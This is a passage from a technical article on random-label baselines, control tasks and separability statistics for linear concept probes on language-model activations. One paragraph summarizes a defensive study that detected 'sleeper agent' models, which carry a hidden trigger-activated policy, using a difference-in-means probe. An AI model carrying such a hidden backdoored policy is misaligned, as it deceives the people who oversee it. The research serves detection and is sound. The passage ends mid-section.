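# Control tasks and random-label baselines for linear concept probes

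## Concept directions and the question a random-label baseline asks

A random-label baseline is a control experiment in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained models. Researchers often report finding a direction in a language model's internal states that represents a concept such as truth, ambition or deception. To check this, they rerun the analysis with random labels. If the random labels yield a direction that performs about as well, the original result had little to do with the concept. Researchers disagree about how much better the direction from the real labels has to perform, and about what they can conclude when it does.

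### Activations and contrast pairs

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers then updates the vectors with information from the earlier text. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both animals and sports, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came before it. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation.

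Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, looked for the concepts of ambition, envy, democracy and investigation in the activations of several open models. One of these, Llama-3-8B, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. At each layer, the team represented each text as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, using either the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. A concept direction is a vector in this space along which texts with the concept should differ from texts without it.

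To find a concept direction, researchers usually write contrast pairs: two prompts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. For ambition, Abdelwahab and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate the structure of a sentence from a Project Gutenberg book, once with the concept and once without. In one pair, Jake confidently announces "I aim to reach a million followers this year", and Sarah posts "I need the followers to see this". The speaker and the verb differ too, so even a careful pair in free text varies in more than the concept. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs that differ in only a single token. Both prompts contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows a behaviour, such as sycophancy, and the other ends with the letter of the opposite answer.

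### Two ways to fit a direction

Write xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ for the activations of the positive and negative members of pair i, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ for their averages over all n pairs. The difference-in-means direction is

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻)

A new activation x gets the score d · x, and the classifier labels it positive if the score lies above the midpoint between the two class averages. The procedure only computes averages and does not search for a good boundary.

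Logistic regression does search. It gives each activation a probability of being positive,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

and picks the weights w and the offset b that minimize

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(xᵢ))] + λ‖w‖²

over N labelled activations, where yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The vector w is the direction. The last term penalizes large weights, which limits how far the boundary can bend to suit individual examples; *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) is one recent study whose probes include it. "Linear probe" is the general name for a linear classifier or regressor that predicts a label from activations, and it covers both procedures.

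Logistic regression and the difference in means, d, can give different directions. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe a model that represents truth along one direction and an independently varying feature along another, not quite at right angles to the first. The difference in means still points along the truth direction, but logistic regression tilts away from it to cancel the interference from the other feature. This tilt helps classify new examples of the same kind, and Marks and Tegmark recover it by multiplying d by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses both versions, plain d to trace how the network builds a concept and the corrected one to measure accuracy. Because the procedures exploit the data differently, a baseline has to use the same procedure as the result it checks.

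### How researchers score a direction

Suppose a researcher has 200 contrast pairs for a concept, which give 400 activations at each layer. The model has the dimensions of Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. The researcher also holds out 100 examples, half of them positive. These dataset sizes are fairly ordinary. Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs and tested on 50 held-out questions, although Abdelwahab and colleagues used far more data, between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept.

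Training accuracy is the share of the 400 training activations that the probe classifies correctly. It means very little when there are ten times as many dimensions as examples, because a linear boundary can normally separate the 400 points whatever their labels. Held-out accuracy is the share of the other 100 examples that the probe classifies correctly. On a test of this size, guessing would average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so 56% would not be clearly better than guessing.

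Accuracy depends on where the threshold sits. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not: it is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one,

AUROC = (1 / n⁺n⁻) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[s(xᵢ⁺) > s(xⱼ⁻)]

where s is the probe's score, n⁺ and n⁻ count the positive and negative test examples, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. For 50 positives and 50 negatives this is the share of 2,500 comparisons that come out the right way round. A useless direction gets about 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

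A researcher who fits a direction at each of the 32 layers and reports the best AUROC is reporting the maximum of 32 noisy numbers, which inflates the result. On the 100 held-out examples, the AUROC of an uninformative direction has a standard deviation of about 0.058, so the best of 32 such directions would average roughly 0.62 if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still occurs in practice. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shuffled the labels that marked medical answers as correct or incorrect, and retrained its probes on four models and four styles of wording. The AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, but at the best layer it reached 0.622 in one of the sixteen combinations. Real labels gave 0.710 to 0.770, which is still clearly higher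 than 0.622, but by less than the gap from 0.488 would suggest. A fair comparison repeats the layer search on the random labels.

### What a high score could mean

Suppose the researcher's best layer reaches a held-out AUROC of 0.95. The procedure might have done well with any labels. The labels might also be confounded with something other than the concept, such as sentence length or a few telltale words. Or the activations might carry the concept, as the researcher hoped to show. These explanations can all be partly true at once.

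Hewitt and Liang (2019) stated the best-known version of the worry about arbitrary labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. If an activation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Their companion blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, points out that nobody would say a camera has learned to classify images just because a neural network can classify its photographs.

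Held-out testing removes much of this worry, but only if the held-out examples differ from the training examples in the relevant ways. If the same word appears in both the training and test sets, a label that the probe memorized for that word in training will also be correct in the test. Two sentences from the same template can cause the same problem if one is in each set, and searching over layers introduces a separate problem.

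A meaningless labelling can test whether the procedure succeeds regardless of the labels. It cannot separate the concept from a confound, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both at the same time, and the score falls to chance whichever of them was responsible. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) supplies a neat illustration with a probe that sorts texts into ten emotions:

| Method | Held-out accuracy |
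|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe with shuffled training labels | 10.6% |
| Classifier on word frequencies, no activations | 54.6% |
| Probe on layer-11 activations | 63.6% |

The shuffled-label baseline shows that the probe would not reach 63.6% on arbitrary labels. But a classifier that uses only word frequencies, without the model's activations, achieves most of that accuracy. This doesn't prove that the probe relies on vocabulary, since people do express emotions in words. However, the evidence that the model adds something to the words is the probe's nine-point margin over the word-frequency classifier, not its 53-point margin over shuffled labels.

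Studies vary in how carefully they interpret random-label baselines. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to distinguish three states of evidence. Accuracy averaged 0.332 with shuffled labels, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 with real ones, which supports the paper's conclusion that the classifier is not simply separating arbitrary classes. Shuffling labels cannot show that a probe reads correctness rather than spurious structure, but *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness* draws that conclusion from its shuffling result.

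### Five baselines

Researchers randomize different parts of the experiment, and the name "random baseline" hides the differences.

| Baseline | What is random | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | The label of each input type, such as a word | The inputs, the set of possible labels, the fitting procedure, and the rule that every occurrence of a type has the same label |
| Shuffled labels | Which example carries which label | The activations, the number of examples per label, the fitting procedure |
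| Random-split pairs | Which member of each pair counts as positive | The pairs, their difference vectors apart from sign, the fitting procedure |
| Random direction | The direction itself, with no fitting | The activations, the real test labels, usually the direction's length |
| Random weights | The weights of the network | The architecture, the inputs, the real labels, the fitting procedure |

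A control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense has a regularity that a probe can learn. If the word "run" is assigned the label 7, it has that label in every sentence, including the held-out ones, so a probe that memorizes words will beat chance on the test. Shuffled labels have no such regularity, so the expected held-out score of a probe trained on them is chance. Recent writing tends to blur this distinction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, and Abdelwahab and colleagues also count training on randomized labels or inputs as a control task. How the labels are shuffled also matters. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* permutes only the training labels and scores the probe against the true test labels.

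Random-split pairs suit the difference-in-means direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, write the pair difference as dᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻ and compute

v = (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ dᵢ

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 by coin toss. One member of every pair still lands on each side, so whatever the two members share, such as the topic or the template, cancels as it did in the real analysis. An ordinary shuffle of all 400 activations loses that, because it can put both members of a pair on the same side.

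The random direction is not fitted to any labels. In *SteerCheck*, random directions were almost perpendicular to the real one, with cosines that had a standard deviation of 0.014. The random-split directions were much more closely related to the real one. Their cosines had a standard deviation of 0.577, and a quarter exceeded 0.5. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), shuffled labels test whether the fitting pipeline alone can produce an effect, while a random direction matched to the activations' covariance tests whether any typical direction would.

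Random directions often fail as detectors. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested random directions at every layer of six models on telling test prompts from ordinary user conversations, and found an AUROC near 0.5 throughout. But Barez and colleagues describe a case where the outcome is less obvious. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden policy that a trigger switches on. They took a difference in means over contrast pairs as simple as a question about doing something dangerous, answered yes or no, and the detector identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%. Their explanation was that triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that many directions separate them. Such a detector may be useful, but its score is weak evidence that the direction represents danger in particular.

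A random-weights baseline keeps the labels but replaces the trained network with a randomly initialized one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scan found regions predictive of social emotions. It argues that probing and several other interpretability methods can produce plausible-looking explanations of randomly initialized networks. If a probe scores as well on such a network as on the trained one, its score reflects the input text and the architecture, not anything learned in training.

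### Four views of the baselines

On the selectivity view, which Hewitt and Liang introduced, a good probe scores high on the real task and low on the control task, and the difference between the two held-out scores measures how far its success reflects the representation. On the information view, success with arbitrary labels depends on the representation as well as the probe, so researchers should measure how much information about the label the activations contain or how compactly a probe can extract it. On the statistical view, the scores from many meaningless labellings form a null distribution for testing the real score, and the number of labellings limits how small the p-value can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used 20 shuffles per category, so its smallest attainable p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. On the intervention view, the researcher adds the direction to the activations and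 checks whether the model's output moves more than it does under a meaningless direction. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), one unit of the real direction shifted the model's verdict by 2.39 logits (units of log-odds), compared with 0.0018 for directions from shuffled labels and 0.0001 for random ones.

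## How often meaningless labels are linearly separable

Supporters of all four views agree that whether a linear boundary can separate arbitrary labels depends on the number of examples, the number of dimensions, and how the activations spread over those dimensions. This explains why a perfect score on training examples can be meaningless, and how high a score on new examples can be by chance.

### Cover's count

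There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the four corners of a square positive or negative. A straight line can separate the positives from the negatives in 14 of them. It fails in the two cases where diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ, known as the XOR problem. *Artificial Neural Networks* (Mehlig, 2019) shows that adding a third dimension solves it, because lifting the two negative corners above the page lets a flat plane pass between them and the positive ones.

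In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted the separable labellings for any number of points in any number of dimensions. For n points in d dimensions, and a linear boundary with an offset b, the share of labellings that are separable is

P(n, d) = 2^(1−n) Σₖ C(n−1, k), with k running from 0 to d

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. For the square this gives (1 + 3 + 3)/8, or 14/16. The points have to be in general position, which means that no three lie on a line in two dimensions, no four lie on a plane in three dimensions, and so on. Beyond that, their location makes no difference. Prüser, Kondor and Engel (2021), in *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry*, give the formula for boundaries through the origin, where the sum stops one term earlier. An offset is equivalent to one more dimension, in which every activation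 has the coordinate 1.

The proof adds one point at a time, and *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) gives a short version. Take a separable labelling of n points and add another point. If a boundary that produces this labelling can pass exactly through the new point, then a slight shift puts the point on either side, and the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise the point can take only one label. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that extend in two ways equals the count for n points in d−1 dimensions. Writing S(n, d) for the number of separable labellings,

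S(n+1, d) = S(n, d) + S(n, d−1)

and Cover's formula is the solution.

The formula also has a reading in coin tosses: P(n, d) is the chance that n−1 fair tosses produce at most d heads. Up to n = d+1 there are at most d tosses, so the chance is 1 and every labelling is separable. At n = 2(d+1) there are 2d+1 tosses. Getting at most d heads is then exactly as likely as getting at most d tails, so the chance is one half. For activations with 4,096 numbers, the formula gives:

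| Examples (n) | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| 400 | 1 |
| 4,097 | 1 |
| 8,018 | 0.975 |
| 8,194 | 0.5 |
| 8,373 | 0.025 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻⁷³ |

A separating boundary therefore exists for the researcher's 400 activations, whatever their labels. Larger datasets can have the same problem. Abdelwahab and colleagues' smallest dataset has 8,296 examples, and about 13% of random labellings of that many points are separable in 4,096 dimensions. If a researcher set aside a fifth of the examples for testing, 6,637 would remain for training, and practically every labelling of those would be separable.

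Cover's count includes labellings with very uneven classes, whereas shuffling the labels keeps the number of examples per label fixed. This difference can change the share of labellings that are separable near the threshold, but not when there are d+1 or fewer examples, because every labelling is then separable.

Random-split pairs follow almost the same rule. A direction w ranks the nominal positive above its partner in every pair if w · (εᵢdᵢ) > 0 for all i, where dᵢ is the pair's difference vector and εᵢ its random sign. Prüser and colleagues show that finding such a direction is Cover's problem for a boundary through the origin. If the difference vectors are in general position, such a direction therefore always exists for up to 4,096 pairs and exists half the time for 8,192.

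### When activations are not in general position

Real activations can violate general position. In a model such as Llama, every occurrence of a token enters the first layer as the same vector. If every prompt ends in the letter A or B, the last-token vectors entering that layer take only two values, and no boundary can give identical vectors different labels. Activations can also lie in a subspace with far fewer than 4,096 dimensions, for example after a researcher compresses them.

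Both problems reduce the number of separable labellings. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that Cover's number is a maximum for any set of points, and *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that the true number is lower whenever general position fails. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the true number. For boundaries through the origin, the upper bound replaces the nominal dimension with the rank of the points, the number of dimensions they span. The lower bound uses the largest number s such that any s of the points are linearly independent.

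They also consider data made up of several components, such as flat subspaces. Cover's halfway point then falls to twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans, because all the examples might come from that component.

If the researcher's 400 activations lay exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace, the share of separable labellings would fall from 1 to about 10⁻⁵⁶. *To See or To Please* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, compresses 1,000 activations to 128 dimensions before fitting a logistic regression. Each round of its five-fold cross-validation trains on about 800 of them. In 128 dimensions, half of all labellings are separable at 258 examples, so a random labelling of the 800 training examples would almost never be separable.

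Without such compression, activations seldom lie exactly in a small subspace. They may vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in the rest, but even that slight variation is enough to restore general position. Cover's count doesn't depend on the width of the gap between the classes. Logistic regression without a penalty can separate classes with a tiny gap by using very large weights, but a penalty on the weights discourages this, and a difference in means is computed without searching for a gap.

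### Measuring separability without training a probe

Manifold capacity theory measures how many dimensions are needed to separate a labelling, not just whether it can be separated. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) applies it to models that reason step by step in writing. The method projects the activations onto a random k-dimensional subspace and checks whether a boundary through the origin can still separate the labels. It usually can when k is large and usually cannot when k is small, and N* is the value of k at which this changes.

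Computing N* does not require trying out subspaces. Multiply each activation xᵢ by its label yᵢ, which is +1 or −1. All the sums of these vectors with non-negative weights form a cone. Then

N* = E‖Π(t)‖²

where t is a random vector with independent standard normal coordinates and Π(t) is the point of the cone nearest to it. For two classes, the manifold capacity is α = 2/N*, so a high capacity means that the labels need few dimensions.

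By Cover's count, a linear boundary through the origin can separate half of all labellings of n points in n/2 dimensions. Random labels on points in general position therefore need about n/2 dimensions, provided the original space has at least that many. Chun and colleagues used 256 items, so N* for random labels is about 128 and α is about 0.016. Real labels with a clearly higher capacity than this are easier to separate than arbitrary ones.

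In their main experiment, Chun and colleagues had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning solve nested true-or-false expressions one piece at a time. The capacity for a piece's answer peaked just before the model wrote that answer, and rose again when the next level of the expression required it. In between, capacity fell nearly to the random baseline, while trained probes stayed above 90% accuracy for the next two pieces. They conclude that the model retained the answer but no longer kept it in a form ready for use. They found the same rise and fall in a task about eligibility rules written in ordinary prose, and in other models, although one of these, gpt-oss-20b, got only 78% of its final answers right.

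Computing manifold capacity does not require choosing a penalty, an optimizer or a split into training and test sets, all of which affect a probe's score. But the capacity is computed from the same examples whose labels define the cone, so it does not measure whether the separation extends to new examples.

### Effective dimension

A difference in means is sensitive to the size of the variation in each direction, which Cover's count ignores. The effective dimension takes it into account. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, with eigenvalues λᵢ (the variances along its perpendicular axes), then

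D = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²) = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

Many papers call this the participation ratio. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains it as the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same value. It equals d if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if all the variance is along a single line.

If activations have a variance of 1 along each of 50 axes and 0.001 along each of the other 4,046, they span all 4,096 dimensions, so a linear boundary can separate the classes under any labelling of 400 activations in general position. Their participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, is only about 58. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes this ratio as a soft lower bound on the rank.

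The Σ used to compute D has to describe variation around the mean, because activations often share a large common component. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.75 between random pairs of text activations in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that generates both images and text. If a researcher scaled such activations to unit length without centring them, D could not exceed 1/0.75², or about 1.8, however much they varied around their mean.

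The estimated dimension also depends on the sample size. *Intention Collapse* (2026) points out that the covariance matrix of N activations has rank at most N−1, which limits any estimate. For Gaussian activations with true dimension D, the estimate from N examples is about DN/(D + N). With 400 examples, a true dimension of 50 would give an estimate of about 44, and one of 4,096 would give about 364.

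Chun and colleagues report participation ratios of only around 10 throughout the model's reasoning, though their items all shared one rigid format and more varied text could well give higher ones. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters and found that the participation ratios of two subspaces it constructed did not rise with model width. If whole activations behave the same way, a wider model makes more labellings separable in Cover's sense without making a difference-in-means probe much better at fitting random labels.

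### Random groups and the difference in means

The following derivation estimates how well a difference in means separates two groups that differ only by chance. It assumes that each group contains m activations, all drawn independently from one Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, and that m and D are large enough for the averages below to be typical of a single split.

The direction is w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Each group mean has covariance Σ/m, so w has covariance 2Σ/m. On the training examples, the gap between the average scores of the two groups is

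w · (μ⁺ − μ⁻) = ‖w‖²

with an expected value of 2 tr(Σ)/m. A squared length cannot be negative, so on average the direction always favours the labels that produced it, even if they are meaningless.

The scores also vary within each group. Their variance is close to wᵀΣw, which has an expected value of 2 tr(Σ²)/m. The score of a random positive minus the score of a random negative therefore has a variance of about 4 tr(Σ²)/m. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero. With Φ as the normal distribution function,

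training AUROC ≈ Φ( [2 tr(Σ)/m] / [2 √(tr(Σ²)/m)] ) = Φ(√(D/m))

If D is 50, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 0.84, for random groups of 50 and Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, for random groups of 200. The nominal dimension d does not appear in the formula.

| Effective dimension | 50 per group | 200 per group | 2,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
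| 4,096 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The researcher's 400 activations correspond to the column for 200 per group. If they varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions, the difference in means would separate random labels almost perfectly in training. With an effective dimension of 50, it would reach only 0.69. An unpenalized logistic regression could still reach 1 if the activations were in general position. For effective dimension D and groups of size m, the corresponding training accuracy of the difference in means is Φ(√(D/2m)) with a threshold midway between the group means. When D is 50, this is 0.76 for groups of 50 and 0.64 for groups of 200.

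These are averages over many random splits. The squared length of w has a relative standard deviation of √(2/D), which is 20% for D = 50 and 45% for D = 10. The top row of the table is therefore only a rough guide to any single split.

### The angle between two meaningless directions

Researchers often compare directions by their cosine. The cosine between two directions drawn uniformly in d dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) checked this rule in the space of a model's trained parameters. Cosines with a random direction had a standard deviation of 8.56 × 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to a d of about 10¹⁰, roughly the number of trained parameters.

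Directions fitted to meaningless labels are not uniform, because they inherit the covariance of the activations. Let w₁ and w₂ be two difference-in-means directions from separate sets of random groups, each Gaussian with covariance cΣ for some constant c. Then E[(w₁ · w₂)²] = c² tr(Σ²), and each squared length has an expected value of c tr(Σ). If the lengths are close to typical,

E[cos²(w₁, w₂)] ≈ tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)² = 1/D

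For D = 50, the typical cosine between the directions fitted to two meaningless labellings is 1/√50, or about 0.14. The uniform rule for d = 4,096 would give 0.016, so a cosine of 0.15 would appear to be almost ten standard deviations from zero even though it is about the size expected from meaningless labels.

Reshuffling the labels on a single set of activations gives almost the same answer, but with D estimated from those activations instead of the true D. The estimate is biased downward, but this doesn't matter here because the directions obtained from shuffled labels lie in the span of the same examples.

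*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* uses the uniform rule as its baseline. It compares a concept's direction in text with its direction in images and divides the cosine by 1/√d, which is between 0.014 and 0.018 for its three models. These scores are correct for uniform random directions but could be too high for directions fitted to random labels. The size of any overestimate depends on whether text and image activations vary in the same directions. If their covariances are Σ₁ and Σ₂, the expected squared cosine is about tr(Σ₁Σ₂)/(tr Σ₁ · tr Σ₂), which is small if the activations vary in different directions.

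For random-split pairs, the relevant matrix is the average of dᵢdᵢᵀ over the pair differences, and flipping the signs of the differences doesn't change it. If all the differences share a large component, perhaps the concept itself, the random-split directions will tend to lie partly along it. This fits the measurements in *SteerCheck*, where the cosines between the random-split directions and the real direction had a standard deviation of 0.577. Squaring that shows that, on average, about a third of a random-split direction's squared length lay along the real one. Luo and colleagues also drew random directions within the eight dimensions of greatest variance, where the expected squared cosine between two draws is 1/8. They caution that overlap with the real direction does not by itself invalidate a random-split test.

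### Training examples and new examples

On new examples, the advantage from fitting disappears. If the label of a test example is independent of the training labels and of all the activations, any probe has a 50% chance of getting it right, whatever the dimension and however well it fitted the training set. Accuracy and AUROC both average 0.5. Their standard deviations on 100 examples, given earlier, come from √(0.25/100) = 0.05 for accuracy and, for AUROC, from

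√((n⁺ + n⁻ + 1) / (12 n⁺n⁻))

which is 0.058 with 50 examples of each label.

In Cover's theory, a new point is ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training labels make it positive and others make it negative. With 400 training examples in general position in 4,096 dimensions, every labelling remains separable after a typical new point is added, so that point is ambiguous. As Häberle and Bölcskei restate Cover's result for large dimensions, practically all new points are ambiguous when β, the number of examples divided by d+1, is below 2. Above 2, the probability that a new point is ambiguous falls to 1/(β − 1). With 10,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, β is 2.44, so about 69% of new points would be ambiguous even for the rare labellings that remain separable.

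A probe can still learn a real concept from 400 examples. Many boundaries fit the training set, and the one the fitting procedure produces can generalize well if positive and negative examples differ in a consistent way. Perfect separation in training isn't evidence of such a consistent difference.

The average of 0.5 depends on the test labels being independent of the training labels. A control task breaks this condition by design, and random-split pairs can break it unintentionally if one member of a pair is in the training set and the other is in the test set. The two members have similar activations but opposite labels, so a probe that has memorized one tends to misclassify the other, and the score can fall below 0.5. Keeping both members in the same set prevents this.

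### The best of 32 layers

Testing on new examples does not remove the inflation from choosing the best layer. Suppose the researcher fits a probe to random labels at each of the 32 layers, and treat the 32 held-out accuracies as independent and normally distributed. The chance that all of them lie below z standard deviations above the mean is Φ(z)³². The average of the largest is then about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. On 100 test examples this gives

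0.5 + 2.07 × 0.05 ≈ 0.60

The best layer would exceed about 0.65 in one search out of twenty. The earlier AUROC figure of 0.62 uses the same multiplier.

A smaller test set makes this worse. With 50 held-out questions, the number Panickssery and colleagues used, the best of 32 uninformative layers would reach an accuracy of 0.65 on average. With 1,000 examples, it would reach only 0.53. *To See or To Please* found something similar when it tested random labels on 1,000 examples in three models. The mean accuracy over layers was between 0.478 and 0.486, and no layer exceeded 0.53.

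If neighbouring layers were so similar that the 32 layers behaved like eight independent ones, the multiplier would drop from 2.07 to 1.42, and the best accuracy on 100 examples would average 0.57. The researcher can avoid the inflation by choosing the layer on one set of held-out examples and scoring it on another, where accuracy on random labels averages 0.5 again.

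## The selectivity view: a good probe should fail on arbitrary labels

A probe can do well on new sentences by memorizing individual words, because the same words appear in the training and test sets, usually with the same labels. On the selectivity view, researchers should measure how well a probe can memorize words, and prefer probes that do it badly.

### The case for control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes* explains the worry with a toy language whose words belong to three parts of speech, Q, R and S. A model represents each word with one of two symbols, which do not distinguish R from S. Real activations also contain information about which word they represent. A probe can combine the two signals and learn from its training labels that one word is an R and another is an S. It will then classify those words correctly in new sentences, even though it learned the distinction from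 the labels, not the model's symbols. The post calls this the probe confounder problem.

To measure selectivity, Hewitt and Liang needed a task that a probe could learn but that no model could have learned in advance. Their control tasks have two properties. Structure means that the label depends only on the word type, so every occurrence of a word gets the same label. Randomness means that each type's label is drawn independently at random. Because the labels are random, the model's knowledge of language doesn't help predict them, and the probe can solve the task only by recognizing each word and recalling its label.

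For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave each word type one of the 45 real tags, drawn at random in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the corpus. Their other task was to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. The answer is a position in the sentence, so they randomly gave each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word or to the last word.

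Memorization only helps with words that the probe has seen. If a share r of the test examples have a type that also occurs in training, and c is the accuracy of guessing, the best possible control accuracy is

r + (1 − r)c

Selectivity is a probe's held-out accuracy on the real task minus its held-out accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang used it to choose between probes and to help interpret the probes' accuracies, but they set no minimum value for it.

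### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using newspaper text from the Penn Treebank. They compared a linear probe with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with one or two hidden layers. The table gives their part-of-speech results in percent. A 10-dimensional MLP has a hidden layer of 10 units instead of 1,000, and a 10-dimensional linear probe has a weight matrix of rank 10.

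| Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Linear, 10-dimensional | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
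| MLP, one hidden layer, 10-dimensional | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers, 10-dimensional | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The default probes have nearly identical accuracy on the real task. But the MLP with one hidden layer also gets 92.8% on random labels, so its 0.1-point lead over the linear probe could easily come from memorizing words. The linear probe can memorize too, though less well, and gets 71.2% on random labels.

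The two probes' errors support the same conclusion. The MLP often labelled singular proper nouns ending in -s as plural, such as "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co.", and the linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP was flexible enough to detect "looks plural" and "is a proper noun" separately and combine them, which would mean that the probe computed its answer itself rather than reading it from the representation.

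Dropout, which switches off random inputs or hidden units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe at the time, but it slightly reduced the selectivity of both MLPs. Dropout is meant to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, and memorizing a word's label creates no such gap because the label is the same in both sets. Small hidden layers worked much better, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also helped at the right strength, as did training the part-of-speech probes on fewer sentences. Stopping training early made little difference for part-of-speech tagging.

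The results for grammatical dependencies were less clear. The simplest probe, a bilinear one, had a selectivity of only 6.6, and here dropout raised it to 16.7. An MLP was more accurate than the bilinear probe on the real task (92.3% against 89.0%), but it scored 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang acknowledge that the simpler probe may miss some syntactic information, so a researcher might reasonably choose the MLP. In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues went further and argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find.

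Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from making the word easier to recognize, rather than from representing parts of speech better. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* says that the result reopens the question without settling it.

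### Shuffling examples is a different test

Shuffling labels among examples does not measure how well a probe can memorize words, because a word's shuffled training labels do not help predict its test labels. Hewitt and Liang drew this distinction between their tasks and earlier experiments that fitted neural networks to completely random labels.

Recent papers often compute "selectivity" from shuffled examples. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes to track the state of symbolic sequences, for example whether a running count is odd or even. For the control, it gave each sequence another sequence's labels. On the odd-or-even task, real accuracy was at least 99.97%. Average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, about the 50% expected by chance, so the selectivity of about 50 points roughly equals the real accuracy minus chance.

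Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This doesn't follow when the control shuffles labels across examples, because every accurate probe will then have high selectivity, including one that has memorized words.

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, use the term "control task" even more loosely. They predicted a text's genre from Mistral-7B's activations, and their control task was a random-weights baseline. This compares two representations but does not measure how much the probe can memorize. A probe can have similar accuracy on two representations but different selectivity. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, an MLP reached 97.1% accuracy on a network with untrained layers and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on ELMo.

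### A control task for a concept direction

Hewitt and Liang labelled words, while a concept direction usually comes from whole texts or prompts. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines a kind of probe direction common in work on truthfulness and steering. It notes that the control-task standard has not been adopted for these directions and "does not transfer unchanged". The following recipe is one way to adapt the standard.

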